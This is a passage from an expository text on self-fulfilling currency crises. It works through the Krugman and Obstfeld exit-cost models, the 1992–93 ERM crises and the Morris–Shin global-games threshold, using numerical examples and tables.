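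Within the zone, the larger the gap, the less sure traders have to be that the government will leave in order to force it out. If they think there is an even chance, the expected devaluation is half the gap. With a gap of 7 percent and C at 0.01, the government does better to leave once traders put the chance above about 43 percent. With a gap of 9 percent, near the top of the zone, 11 percent is enough. With a gap of 5.5 percent, near the bottom, they must be at least 82 percent sure.

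Timothy Kehoe, an economist who commented on Krugman's paper, changed the order of events in the model. In his version, people act in the morning on a guess about the exchange rate the government will set that afternoon, and the economy suffers if they guess wrong. He found the same zone. The two versions give different answers only when people know the gap will keep growing, which matters for the argument about 1992.

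### What a higher exit cost changes

A government might hope to end such attacks by making exit more painful, for example by tying its reputation more publicly to the peg. If it raises C from 0.01 to 0.04, the zone now runs from 10 to 20 percent. A gap of 7 percent is safe, because staying costs at most 0.0196, less than C, even when everyone expects an exit.

But the zone has also become twice as wide. At a gap of 12 percent, the government would previously have left whatever people expected. Now it will stay if they trust it and leave if they don't. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the square root of C, so in this example the upper one is always twice the lower one. A higher exit cost protects a promise against small gaps, but self-fulfilling exits remain possible at larger ones. Those exits also do more damage, since the government incurs the higher C.

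As the gap grows, the government needs a higher exit cost to be safe from attack. The exit cost must be above 0.0196 at a gap of 7 percent, and above four times that at 14 percent.

The exit cost can also fall without the government doing anything. If C drops from 0.04 to 0.01 while the gap stays at 7 percent, a peg that nobody could have brought down enters the crisis zone. Obstfeld suggests in *The Logic of Currency Crises* that the Danish vote of June 1992 may have had this effect. Breaking a parity looked less shameful once the single currency was in doubt.

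The other way to shrink the zone is to reduce b, the harm done by an expected devaluation. If b were zero, the two thresholds would coincide and expectations would make no difference. If b were 3 and C were 0.01, the zone would stretch from 2.5 to 10 percent. Two countries with the same gap and the same exit cost can therefore be in quite different danger if an expected devaluation hurts one more than the other.

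### Public debt

Obstfeld's 1994 paper offers two explanations of why a government would choose to give in to an attack. One is the public debt.

In this model the government borrows this year and repays next year. It can raise the money through taxes, or it can devalue. A devaluation raises prices, which reduces the real value of the government's debt in its own currency. The government dislikes both high taxes and inflation. Lenders set the interest rate before the government decides, so it has to take the rate as given.

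Suppose the government has to refinance 100 billion florins of debt and dollar loans pay 5 percent. If lenders trust the peg, they charge 5 percent and the government will owe 105 billion. If they expect the florin to lose a tenth of its dollar value, they charge 16.7 percent and it will owe 116.7 billion. If the government then devalues as expected, the lenders earn the same return as on dollar loans. But if it keeps the peg, it must raise an extra 11.7 billion florins in taxes to pay the lenders who expected it to devalue.

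The larger the debt, the more tax revenue a given devaluation saves. The government's preferred devaluation therefore rises with the interest rate, which in turn rises with the devaluation that lenders expect. Obstfeld shows that these two relationships can both hold at more than one interest rate. Adding a fixed exit cost produces the pattern from Krugman's formula. The government keeps the peg at the low rate because devaluing isn't worth the exit cost, but it devalues at the high rate despite that cost.

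How much this matters depends on when the debt falls due. If the government has to refinance only 10 billion florins this year, the same doubt costs it 1.2 billion instead of 11.7 billion. Long-term debt alone won't protect a government running a deficit, because it has to borrow to cover the deficit too, so Obstfeld looks at all the cash it must raise while the doubt lasts. In Italy much of the debt carried a floating interest rate, so a rise in rates affected the government almost as if it had to refinance everything at once.

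In principle, a government can avoid the bad outcome by borrowing all it needs in a foreign currency, such as marks, because devaluing does not shrink that debt. But Obstfeld finds that borrowing only a small amount this way can make the bad outcome worse. With less debt in its own currency, the government needs a bigger devaluation to save the same amount of tax. Lenders anticipate this and charge higher interest.

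Kehoe describes in his comment how the Mexican government spent much of 1994 replacing its peso debt with short-term bonds linked to the dollar, which carried much lower interest rates and protected investors from a devaluation. When the government devalued the peso in late December, investors began to fear that it couldn't repay the bonds. At three auctions over the next few weeks, it offered $1.5 billion of them and sold $143 million. Kehoe regards this as a self-fulfilling crisis, because the refusal to buy new bonds deprived the government of the money it needed to repay the old ones. Linking the debt to the dollar had removed the temptation to reduce it by devaluing, but lenders could still refuse to renew loans that were due within weeks.

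### Wages and unemployment

Obstfeld's other explanation is about jobs. Employers and unions agree on wages one period ahead and try to keep them in line with prices. If they expect a devaluation, they expect higher prices and settle on higher wages. An unforeseen shock, good or bad, then hits the economy. The government sees the shock before deciding whether to keep the peg.

If workers expect a devaluation, they negotiate higher wages. If the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed, wages have gone up but prices haven't. Firms find it less profitable to produce, so output falls and people lose their jobs. A devaluation would raise prices to match the wages already agreed. The expectation of a devaluation has therefore created some of the unemployment that makes a devaluation attractive.

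Obstfeld works through an example in which the shock can change output by up to 3 percent in either direction, with every value equally likely. The government wants output to be 1 percent above its normal level. Given the exit cost, it devalues whenever output would otherwise be more than about 3.2 percent below that target. Two sets of expectations are consistent with these assumptions.

In the better equilibrium, people expect an average devaluation of 1.23 percent per period. The government devalues only when the shock lowers output by more than about 1 percent, which happens roughly one time in three. In the worse equilibrium, it devalues unless the shock raises output by more than 2.3 percent, so it devalues nearly nine times in ten. Obstfeld reports an expected devaluation of 5.71 percent for this case, but his equation gives about 4.6 percent.

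In a period with no shock, a 1.2 percent rise in wages leaves output 2.2 percent below the target, and the government keeps the peg. A 4.6 percent rise leaves output 5.6 percent below the target, and the government devalues.

Even in the better case, the peg is hardly firm, because Obstfeld chose a government that is quite ready to devalue. He calls it "rather accommodative" and reports that, with other patterns of shocks, much stricter governments can also face more than one possible outcome.

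He returned to the subject in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995), published as an article the following year, where high unemployment is again the source of the crisis. Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, presents a simple version of that model with no random shocks. The government abandons the peg if

C < k × (s + α × expected devaluation)²

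Here s is the distance between normal output and the government's target, and α measures how strongly output responds when prices differ from what people expected. The number k lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for a government that strongly dislikes inflation. The formula has the same form as Krugman's, but with the disappointing level of output in place of the gap.

Suppose that s is 2 percent, α is 1 and the government cares equally about output and inflation, so that k is one half. If the government leaves the peg when people expect it to, it will devalue by 2 percent. The peg falls under full trust if C is below 0.0002, and under full doubt if C is below 0.0008. If the exit cost is between these values, the peg survives under full trust but falls under full doubt.

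In this version, devaluing leaves employment no higher than it would be under a trusted peg. Workers expected the devaluation and raised their wages to match, so output ends up at its normal level. The government also incurs the exit cost and has inflation. It leaves anyway because, with those wages already agreed, staying would be worse.

Wages and debts also change slowly, so a peg outside the crisis zone is less secure than the formula suggests. In his published comment on Krugman's paper, Obstfeld objected that the formula treats the government's preferred exchange rate as given, although past expectations help determine it. Suppose the gap is 4 percent and the zone starts at 5 percent. If unions worry for a year about a possible devaluation and push up costs by 2 percent, the gap grows to about 6 percent, and an attack can then break a peg that was safe a year earlier.

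### Mortgages and banks

Any part of the economy that suffers from high interest rates can play a role similar to that of the public debt. Obstfeld mentions mortgages, banks and firms' balance sheets.

Britain's variable-rate mortgages gave it a large b. On a £50,000 loan, an increase from 10 to 15 percent would add £2,500 a year in interest if the lender passed it on in full. The same announcement would affect a country far less if its homeowners had fixed their rates for many years.

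A jump in short-term interest rates hurts banks because they usually lend for longer than they borrow. They must pay more for deposits at once, while their income from old loans changes little and some borrowers stop paying. In *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2000) propose a theory of crises that strike the banks and the currency together. The government's guarantee to the banks links the two and can make an expected devaluation self-fulfilling.

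All these costs depend on how long the high rates last, which the single-period formula leaves out. Sweden survived its 500 percent overnight rate because the Riksbank soon brought it down. A year at 15 percent might have been harder on its banks and borrowers. Calculations with a and b show why doubt can force an exit, but not how long the doubt must last.

### Why full precommitment would remove the second outcome

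In both of Obstfeld's models, people lend money or agree on wages before the government chooses what to do. Two outcomes are possible because the government's best choice depends on what they have already done.

Suppose instead that the government could irrevocably rule out devaluation. Lenders would then have no reason to charge for the risk, so the interest rate would stay at the foreign level, and unions would ask for no extra wages. In Krugman's formula the expected devaluation would be zero, and the government would bear only the cost of the gap. A rumour of exit would have no effect, because acting on it would only lose money.

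Obstfeld notes that a government able to bind itself would let the exchange rate respond to unforeseen changes in output, but would rule out devaluing to offset high wages or to push output above its normal level. Unions would then gain nothing by raising wages in anticipation of a devaluation, and the government could still help the economy in a recession.

A government that adopts an absolute peg gives up that flexibility, and the loss can be large. At a gap of 15 percent, with C at 0.01, staying costs 0.0225 even if everybody trusts the peg. A government that could leave would do so at less than half that cost, but one with an absolute peg would have to bear the full 0.0225.

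Obstfeld doesn't think a sovereign government can bind itself this tightly. It can instead accept an exit cost, which works like an escape clause that it will use only in serious trouble. This can be better than either a rigid peg or no peg, as long as people agree on how serious the trouble must be. But that threshold depends on interest rates and wages, which depend on when people expect the government to use the clause.

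### Which promises can be attacked

Discussions of currency crises often conflate three claims about a peg: that the government can abandon it, that the government would abandon it under pressure, and that speculators can therefore break any peg that can be abandoned. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and the first two can be true of a peg even if the third is false.

In the example with C at 0.01, a government whose gap is 3 percent could abandon its commitment at any time. But even if every trader were certain that it would, staying would cost only 0.0036, which is less than C, so it would stay. Anyone who had sold the currency short would lose the interest on the position.

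At a gap of 7 percent, the government would keep the peg unless an attack put it under enough pressure. At 12 percent, it will leave even if nobody attacks, so speculators may affect when it leaves but don't cause the exit. In the model, a peg that the government can abandon can fall to a self-fulfilling attack only if the gap is inside the crisis zone.

In 1995 Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz argued that the possibility of self-fulfilling crises made fixed exchange rates unworkable wherever capital could move freely. Countries would have to float, adopt a common currency or bring back capital controls. Krugman replied that even if speculators can overthrow some sustainable pegs, it does not follow that they can overthrow every peg. They cannot force a government with a small gap and a high exit cost to abandon its peg.

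Obstfeld called much of this an attack on a straw man. The theory was never that speculators could attack "any time, any place", and his own papers had described some conditions good enough to rule out a crisis and others bad enough to guarantee one. Returning to his comparison with bank runs, he wrote that some banks are so strong that no run could close them and others are bound to fail, but a bank between these extremes can fail because of temporary bad luck. Angeletos finds the same three ranges in a simple model of a bank, depending on how much cash and other liquid assets it holds.

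A trader using this theory has to estimate where a particular peg lies, because no published statistic gives the gap or the exit cost. The gap also changes, so a peg that is safe this year may be in the zone next year. Krugman and Obstfeld agreed that the zone exists but disagreed about how long a peg can remain inside it before someone attacks.

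## Whether the crises of 1992 and 1993 were self-fulfilling

The fact that sterling fell after an attack doesn't show that the crisis was self-fulfilling. In the 1979 model of draining reserves, speculators also bring the peg down sooner than it would have fallen on its own, but opinion has no influence on the date. Krugman therefore proposed a stricter test in 1996. If Britain left only because people came to expect it, a similar attack should also have worked several months earlier, because sterling must have spent those months in the crisis zone, where the peg held only because people trusted it.

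Krugman doubted that a peg can stay in the zone for long. His argument assumes that the government leaves once staying costs more than leaving, and that expectations of a devaluation tomorrow raise the cost of staying today. It also assumes that the gap will keep growing until the government would leave even if everyone trusted it, and that traders know all this. Kehoe and Obstfeld, who discussed the paper when he presented it at a conference, each rejected at least one of these assumptions.

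### If the gap is certain to grow

In the earlier example, with a and b both 1 and an exit cost of 0.01, the crisis zone covers gaps from 5 to 10 percent. Suppose the gap is 4 percent in January and everyone knows that it will widen by one percentage point a month. According to Krugman, a gap might widen steadily because prices keep rising faster than abroad, debts mount, the unemployed use up their savings and benefits, or a weak government is approaching an election.

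| Month | Gap | Devaluation next month, if the peg lasts that long | Cost of staying if people expect that devaluation | Government's choice if C is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 5% | 0.0081 | stays |
| February | 5% | 6% | 0.0121 | leaves |
| March | 6% | 7% | 0.0169 | leaves |
| April | 7% | 8% | 0.0225 | leaves |
| May | 8% | 9% | 0.0289 | leaves |
| June | 9% | 10% | 0.0361 | leaves |
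| July | 10% | 11% | 0.0441 | leaves |
| August | 11% | – | 0.0121 even with full trust | leaves |

In August, the government will leave whatever people think. In July, traders therefore know that a devaluation of 11 percent is at most a month away. They demand higher interest, which raises the loss from staying to 0.0441, so the government leaves in July. Traders can foresee that in June, so the government leaves in June, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to February. It does not extend to January, because even if everyone is sure of an exit in February, the loss from staying through January is only 0.0081, and the government stays.

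So the exit comes in February, almost as soon as the peg enters the zone. With smaller monthly steps, it would come exactly at the bottom of the zone. A trader would trust the peg in April only if she believed the market would still trust it in May, June and July, and she knows that it can't last past August.

Krugman concluded that the newer models allow more than one outcome because they drop the assumption that conditions keep getting worse. He thought theorists had been wrong to attribute the multiple outcomes to the government weighing jobs against credibility instead of spending its reserves until they are gone.

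### If the gap may grow or shrink

Few pegs are so plainly doomed, and Krugman also considered a gap that moves at random. In each period it rises a step with probability p, and otherwise it falls a step. Suppose it now stands just below 10 percent. With probability p it will pass 10 percent in the next period, and the government will then leave whatever people think. Even the most trusting trader must therefore expect a devaluation of about p times the gap, and this expectation makes staying more expensive now. The government leaves if

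((a + p × b) × g)² > C

Traders at the next smaller gap then have the same worry about this one, and the reasoning moves down a step at a time. It stops at a gap of

g = √C / (a + p × b)

Below this limit, the peg can survive if people trust it. If a and b are 1, C is 0.01 and p is 0.5, the limit is 6.7 percent, so the crisis zone runs from 5 to 6.7 percent instead of from 5 to 10 percent.

| Chance that the gap grows in the next period (p) | Crisis zone |
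|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 10% |
| 0.1 | 5% to 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 5% to 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% to 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 5% to 5.3% |
| 1 | none |

Krugman also uses a weighted average of the two original thresholds as a shortcut, which gives a limit of 7.5 percent when p is 0.5. The shortcut doesn't follow from his inequality, which gives the correct figure of 6.7 percent.

The zone shrinks even if improvement is the more likely outcome, as when p is 0.3. How much it shrinks depends on how often bad news can arrive. In Krugman's model, the gap moves in every period. But if a gap usually stays the same from one week to the next, and has only a one in twenty chance of growing, the limit is 9.5 percent and the zone keeps nearly all its width.

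On these figures, self-fulfilling crises remain possible unless the gap is certain to grow. Obstfeld noticed this and wrote in his published comment that Krugman had "basically ceded the ground" to people who worry about the stability of fixed rates.

Krugman had another reason to think the zone was narrow. A very large trader could sell a currency short and then set off the crisis himself by letting others know he was selling. Other traders would follow if they expected enough others to do the same, even if they didn't think he knew anything special. They might even attack without waiting for him, as soon as an attack could work. Obstfeld replied that such a trader would be irresistibly tempted to lie. He could start a scare about a sound currency such as the Austrian schilling, buy schilling debt cheaply, and then announce that the Austrian defences were impenetrable. Traders would learn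 to distrust him. Krugman himself saw a gap in his argument, since a trader whom everyone expects to cause a crisis may find it hard to profit from one.

### Which expectations hurt the government

Kehoe questioned the link in Krugman's formula between an expected devaluation tomorrow and the harm to the government today. Interest rates work this way, since a lender in July wants compensation for what may happen in August. But in Obstfeld's model, unions certain of an August devaluation will ask for more pay in August and have no reason to ask for more in July. The expected devaluation puts no pressure on the government in July, so the backward reasoning never starts, and the crisis zone keeps its full width until the gap reaches 10 percent. Krugman acknowledged in a footnote that his method doesn't work in Obstfeld's wage model, because nobody in it has a reason to look more than one period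 ahead.

Kehoe then put both kinds of expectation into one formula:

cost of staying = (a × g + b₁ × devaluation expected now + b₂ × devaluation expected next period)²

Suppose a is 1, b₁ is 0.75, b₂ is 0.25 and C is 0.01. If people expect an exit both now and in the next period, the government leaves at any gap above 5 percent. If they trust it for now but know that it will leave in the next period, it leaves only at gaps above 8 percent. Certainty that the peg will eventually fall therefore narrows the zone in which beliefs determine the outcome, but the zone still runs from 5 to 8 percent.

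Kehoe saw no way to choose between the formulas without a model in which people plan over several periods. The British case gives some reason to prefer Krugman's version, at least for the last days of the peg. The immediate threat to the government came from interest rates and variable-rate mortgages, which respond to what traders expect next. Wage contracts probably mattered more in the two years before, when unemployment was rising.

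### Whether the gap follows a path of its own

Obstfeld's comment challenged the assumption that everyone can see where the gap is heading. He had already objected that past expectations help determine the gap through wages and debts. This matters because the backward reasoning needs a fixed date to start from. If unions and lenders stay calm, the gap may stop at 8 percent and the government may never be forced to leave, but if they worry, the gap may reach 11 percent by May. The table for January to August therefore describes only one of several possible futures, and which one occurs depends partly on what people expect.

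He also pointed out that an ordinary recession looks like a steady decline while it lasts. A trader in the summer of 1992 could see British unemployment rising, but she couldn't tell whether it would keep rising until the government gave up or start falling within a couple of quarters.

Obstfeld added that theorists had left out the declining trend on purpose, because they already knew that a doomed peg would fall. The open question was whether speculators could break a peg that wasn't obviously doomed, and he thought Krugman came close to denying that such cases exist. If every country that gets into difficulty was certain to devalue anyway, no country ever suffers merely from a temporary shortage of confidence, and few people would accept the same claim about banks.

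Krugman answered the discussants only briefly. He thought changing the model's details was unlikely to overturn his conclusions. He said he had written the paper after hearing people claim that speculators could attack any fixed rate, however responsible the government's policies.

### Economic policy before and after attacks

If Krugman's 1979 model is right, deficits and money growth should be high before an attack. If the attack is self-fulfilling, they need not be high, but policy should usually become looser afterwards, because the attack pushes the government into the policies that speculators expected.

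Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, looked for these patterns in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They identified attacks by large movements in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, so they could count attacks that governments had beaten off. They then compared the economies around the time of these attacks with the same economies in calm periods.

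Outside the ERM, the evidence fit the older theory. Budget deficits, inflation, credit growth and trade balances all differed significantly before attacks, and in the expected direction. Few variables behaved differently before attacks inside the ERM. Reserves and perhaps interest rates did, but they were part of the definition of an attack. Money growth and inflation also differed, but in the opposite direction from what the older theory predicts.

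This was widely taken as evidence for self-fulfilling crises. But Eichengreen and colleagues also found little sign that ERM governments loosened policy after an attack, so the data largely lacked the changes expected both before and after an attack. Britain did loosen policy, cutting its official interest rate from 10 percent before the crisis to 6 percent about four months later. The sample covers every attack on an ERM currency since 1979, so it provides only a little evidence about September 1992, and it provides none about the French crisis of 1993.

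They found a sharper contrast when they looked at the countries that changed their parities. ERM members that did so had higher inflation, faster money and credit growth, bigger deficits and weaker trade balances. Many of these changes were the negotiated realignments of the early 1980s, but the pattern still suggests that ordinary economic weakness did much to determine which parities changed.

Krugman thought the data showed no policy shift mostly because the measurements were poor. In the newer models, policy changes after an attack, so finding no change is evidence against them too. He added that the decision to leave a peg is political and depends on how much patience voters have left, which budget statistics don't measure. A crisis can also come without a visible break just before it, because a slow decline can bring a government to its limit.

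### Why interest rates gave so little warning

Traders' doubts about a peg raise interest rates. If they see a one in ten chance each month of a 10 percent devaluation, they will want an annual interest rate about 12 percentage points above Germany's. If they put the chance at one in a hundred, they will want only about 1.2 points more than the German rate.

According to Bordo and Schwartz (1996), in *Why Clashes Between Internal and External Stability Goals End in Currency Crises*, a 1994 article by Rose and Lars Svensson found that the difference between German interest rates and those of other members didn't signal the September crisis until late August.

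Obstfeld's 1994 table of returns, the source of the earlier Swedish figures, shows how much this cost investors. A German who rolled over one-month sterling deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.67 percent a year in marks, against 9.56 percent on mark deposits. Over those two years, 100 marks would have grown to about 103 instead of 120. From January 1990 to October 1992, lira deposits returned 6.42 percent a year in marks, against 9.22 percent on mark deposits.

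A single devaluation can't show whether investors misjudged the odds. If the true chance of a British exit during those two years was one in twenty, a small premium was fair, and the investors who took these losses were unlucky.

Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff used this calm to argue for self-fulfilling crises. If traders were rational and thought an exit unlikely, it was unlikely. A large shock to the economy might explain why it happened anyway, but Obstfeld and Rogoff saw none large enough. A sudden change in traders' beliefs could explain it without such a shock. Economists call the trigger for such a change a sunspot, an event that matters only because people treat it as a signal.

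Krugman called the argument ingenious but wasn't persuaded. If traders knew that sterling was in a zone where opinion alone could bring it down, they should have charged for that risk too. The argument works only if sunspots are rare, and nobody had explained why they should be. He also thought there had been real shocks. The Danish vote and the very close French campaign revealed that the public was much less keen on monetary union than its leaders were, which gave traders new information about how long governments would put up with high interest rates.

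He then had to explain why traders had missed dangers that economists had been pointing out. He had himself published an article on the looming European recession in December 1990. He answered that the markets were probably just short-sighted, and admitted that this badly undermines both his own theory and Obstfeld's. Obstfeld argued further that traders who fail to notice a recession can hardly work backwards through a chain of future exits to find the first date on which an attack would succeed.

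Obstfeld also objected that if conditions were getting steadily worse, with some random variation, the chance of an exit should have risen month by month, and interest rates with it. Interest rates didn't rise. This is good evidence against a slow decline that traders could foresee, but much weaker evidence against sudden political news, which would also leave interest rates low until it broke. Still, Obstfeld wondered why the June news hadn't set off the crisis in July or August, since traders knew little more in early September.

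### Which currencies fell

Comparing countries might help, because speculators left some currencies alone and attacked others without breaking their pegs. Krugman examined France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain. In all five, output had fallen well below normal and inflation was low or falling, so the textbook remedy was lower interest rates, which the peg ruled out. In Italy, Spain and Sweden, prices had also been rising faster than in Germany, and their goods had become steadily more overpriced. Britain and France had no such trend, but their unemployment was growing, and estimates of the cost of German reunification kept going up.

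France was the disputed case. It had lower inflation than Germany, a smaller budget deficit and a current account surplus where Germany had a deficit, so many commentators thought an attack on the franc couldn't have a rational basis. Krugman answered that France's figures were good because the peg was hurting its economy. If one of two identical countries borrows heavily and raises interest rates to contain the inflation, the other must match those rates to keep its peg. The second country's economy then slows, which reduces its imports and its inflation. Its figures become better than its neighbour's, but its government has a stronger motive to abandon the peg.

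Obstfeld picked Belgium and Norway instead. Belgium's public debt was as large as Italy's, but the Belgian franc was worth about the same in 1995 as in 1992. Norway had weak banks and rising unemployment, but it also had a current-account surplus, more public assets than debts and little or no overvaluation, and forecasters expected a recovery. Norway kept its peg through the attacks of early autumn but abandoned it in December 1992. If weak fundamentals made the exits inevitable, it is hard to see why Norway left its peg and Belgium didn't.

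The French franc crisis of 1993 is the most instructive evidence on either side. The French government had been pressing Germany for lower interest rates. On Thursday 29 July the Bundesbank left its discount rate unchanged, and by Friday speculators were selling the French, Belgian, Danish, Spanish and Portuguese currencies. Eichengreen and Naef find in the Bundesbank's archives that the bank spent about 47 billion marks supporting the franc in those two days. On 2 August the members widened most of the ERM bands from 2.25 percent to 15 percent on either side of the central rate, effectively giving up the original promise.

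France was now free to let its currency fall a long way. The franc fell below its old floor for a while, so speculators made some money, but by 1995 it was close to its old rate against the mark again. Obstfeld thought it inconceivable that France would have accepted the wider bands without the attack. Its leaders were too committed to monetary union to want a devaluation for its own sake.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that speculators had merely foreseen what the French government wanted to do. But it doesn't fit the simple self-fulfilling story very well either. In Krugman's formula, a government that abandons its peg moves straight to the rate it prefers. If France preferred a rate close to the old one, the gap between its peg and its preferred rate was small, and the peg should have been safe whatever traders believed. Perhaps conditions improved after the exit, as Obstfeld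 suggests. Or perhaps traders expected a bigger fall than the government ever wanted, in which case they were partly wrong, although both theories assume that traders' expectations are correct.

Peter Garber, who also commented on the paper, offered an explanation that does not require a second possible outcome. He saw every attack on an ERM currency as an attack on the Bundesbank's willingness to keep buying its partners' currencies. That willingness had a limit that outsiders did not know, and traders learned a little more about it from each crisis. Sterling was attacked after the lira because supporting the lira had made the Bundesbank less willing to keep buying. This explanation resembles the 1979 model, with limited German credit in place of limited reserves of gold or dollars. It explains the sequence of attacks better than it explains why France gave way, because the Bundesbank supported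 the franc on a very large scale.

Eichengreen and Naef find that a cause from outside Europe, the fall of the dollar against the mark, accounts for a significant part of the pressure on the other European currencies. Anyone who looked only at each country's own budget and inflation would miss this, and might then attribute the crisis to market opinion. They also show that the strain was uneven and began early. In April 1992, two months before the Danish vote, the Finnish and Swedish central banks were already intervening heavily, and both countries had troubled banks. Eichengreen and Naef tested for lasting shifts in pressure during 1992 and found one at the Danish vote only for Italy and Ireland. They regard domestic weakness, self-fulfilling pressure and the dollar as compatible explanations.

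### Why the data cannot decide

Suppose that a country's gap was 7 percent throughout 1992. In one version, C was 0.01 all year, so the peg was in the crisis zone, and people stopped trusting it in September. In another version, C was 0.04 in the spring, when no attack could have succeeded. Then the government unexpectedly lost the political support it needed, and C dropped to 0.004. At that point it would have abandoned the peg even if everyone had trusted it, because the loss from staying was at least 0.0049.

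The record looks the same whether the peg was fragile or strong in the spring. Unemployment is the same, and spring interest rates are low, either because people trusted a fragile peg or because they rightly thought a strong one safe. In both cases, a rush of selling is followed by an exit and lower interest rates. The cases differ only in the exit cost, for which nobody publishes a figure.

Economists call this observational equivalence, and Garber describes another form of it, as do Eichengreen and colleagues. Suppose one government will cut interest rates in October whatever happens, and traders find out and attack in September. A second government will cut rates only if an attack forces it off the peg. The attack and the later cut look identical in both cases, but the attack caused the cut only in the second. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the government would have done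 without an attack. Garber adds that traders may be mistaken about the government's plans, since they attack based on what they believe.

Krugman's own test has the same difficulty. Obstfeld and Rogoff were sure that the September attack on sterling would also have succeeded in August. Krugman replied that they knew this only because they had since learned how little the British government would endure to defend the pound. Sweden fought off an attack in September by raising its overnight rate to 500 percent, and for all anyone knew in August, Britain would have done the same.

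Bordo and Schwartz thought that history could settle the matter. They reviewed crises from 1797 to 1994 and each time found a conflict between the fixed rate and the government's domestic goals. They concluded that every crisis others had called self-fulfilling "can also be explained by fundamentals". This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the crises were inevitable. If unemployment, debt, competitiveness and a surprising referendum all count as fundamentals, a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find one that was bad enough to explain it. To show that a crisis was inevitable, she would also have to show that countries with equally bad fundamentals always had one, and Belgium is evidence against that.

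Both sides could therefore read the same findings as support. Krugman told the conference that the secret of empirical work is to define your hypothesis so that failing to find anything confirms it, a remark he credited to the economist Jeffrey Frankel. He thought both he and his opponents had been doing this. Garber saw a political motive, since officials would rather blame speculators than their own policies. Obstfeld rejected this, noting that in the newer models a government can be very much to blame, for example for running up the debts that let an attack succeed.

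### What holds on either reading

Everyone in the dispute agreed that the condition of the economy mattered, and Krugman found a strong motive to leave in all five of his cases. They disagreed about whether that motive was strong enough to make exit certain.

The attacks also mattered whether or not the crises were self-fulfilling. In the example with the growing gap, the peg would have ended in August anyway, but speculators end it in February. A minister who said in February that he would have kept the peg without the attack would be right, though he could not have kept it for good.

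Investors lent to Britain and Italy at interest rates only modestly above Germany's until a few weeks before the two countries left the Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. The investors may have been short-sighted, unlucky or surprised by politics, but in any case a government would have been wrong to take low interest rates that June as a sign that its promise to hold its exchange rate was secure.

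Some pegs are safe from attack, as the thresholds showed, but speculators don't always just hasten the inevitable. Even in Krugman's own model, their beliefs decide the outcome over part of the range whenever conditions might improve. Obstfeld and Krugman both expected a government whose position is certain to deteriorate to lose its peg, so the practical advice in that case is the same. Obstfeld thought that such a government should not fix its exchange rate at all.

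Neither theory explains why so many traders sold sterling on the same day. Krugman's backward reasoning gives a date for the attack only if traders all have the same information and trust one another to draw the same conclusions. If traders' beliefs decide the outcome instead, something must still change thousands of minds at once, and calling it a sunspot doesn't identify it.

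## What makes many attackers move at once

The exit-cost model does not explain why an attack starts when it does. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) says that, by most accounts, speculators could have broken the ERM's pegs for at least two years before they did, and Mexico's for perhaps a year.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin thought this difficulty came from theorists' assumption that every trader knows the state of the economy exactly and knows that everyone else does too. When they assumed instead that each trader observes the economy with a small private error, the crisis zone shrank to a single point.

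### Three regions

In Morris and Shin's model, the government's cost of defending the peg rises with the share of speculators who attack and falls as the economy gets stronger. Each speculator either pays a fee to sell one unit of the currency short or does nothing. The model has three regions, much like those of the exit-cost model. Morris and Shin call the currency unstable where the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks, and stable where abandoning it would move the exchange rate too little to cover the fee. In the crisis zone between these regions, the currency is "ripe for attack", and each speculator should attack only if the others do.

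Economists call this a coordination game. If each player also sees the fundamentals with a small private error, it is a global game, a term Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme coined in 1993.

A simpler version uses only two numbers, the strength of the promise, θ, and the cost of an attack, c. The promise falls if the share of traders who attack is at least θ. It therefore falls without any attack when θ is 0 or less, and survives even if everyone attacks when θ is above 1. An attack pays 1 if it succeeds, so a trader breaks even when the chance of success is c.

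The earlier figures can be roughly restated in these terms. In the exit-cost example with C at 0.01, a government with a gap of 7 percent abandoned its commitment once traders put the chance of an exit above 43 percent. If the share of traders who sell does as much harm as that probability did, the government's promise has a strength of 0.43. For the florin speculator, c was about 0.025 at 8 percent interest and 0.2 at 29 percent.

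### How small errors produce one threshold

Suppose c is 0.2 and each trader's estimate of the strength is wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The traders have no other information.

A promise with a strength of 0 or less falls by itself. A trader whose estimate is 0.03 knows that the true strength is between −0.02 and 0.08, so she sees one chance in five that the promise will fall by itself. That is just enough to make an attack worthwhile, whatever she thinks the others will do. Everyone with a lower estimate will therefore attack. If they all do, promises with a strength of up to about 0.07 fall too. Traders can work this out, so those with estimates up to about 0.10 also attack, which brings down slightly stronger promises, and so on.

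The same reasoning works down from the highest estimates. Nobody with an estimate above 1.03 will attack, so promises stronger than 0.98 survive, which discourages traders with slightly lower estimates from attacking.

| Rounds of reasoning | Promises certain to fall | Promises certain to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0 | above 1 |
| 1 | up to 0.07 | above 0.98 |
| 5 | up to 0.30 | above 0.92 |
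| 10 | up to 0.49 | above 0.88 |
| 20 | up to 0.68 | above 0.83 |
| 50 | up to 0.79 | above 0.80 |

The two columns meet at 0.8, so a promise survives if it is stronger than that and falls if it is weaker. Andrew Atkeson set out a proof of this kind in his comment on Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*.

There is a shorter route to the same number, which looks only at the trader who is exactly undecided. Here her estimate is 0.83. If the true strength is 0.78, everybody else has a lower estimate than hers and attacks. If it is 0.88, everybody else has a higher estimate and nobody attacks. She considers all the strengths between those two equally likely, so she also considers every share of attackers equally likely, from none to all. At the threshold θ*, the attack succeeds if the share is at least θ*, and the chance of that is 1 − θ*. She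 is undecided when this chance equals the cost:

1 − θ* = c, so θ* = 1 − c

The result does not depend on the size of the error. Promises weaker than 0.8 fall if c is 0.2, but only those weaker than 0.4 fall if c is 0.6. On the rough translation above, the crisis zone of 5 to 10 percent in the exit-cost example shrinks to a single gap, 5.6 percent if c is 0.2 and 7.1 percent if c is 0.6.

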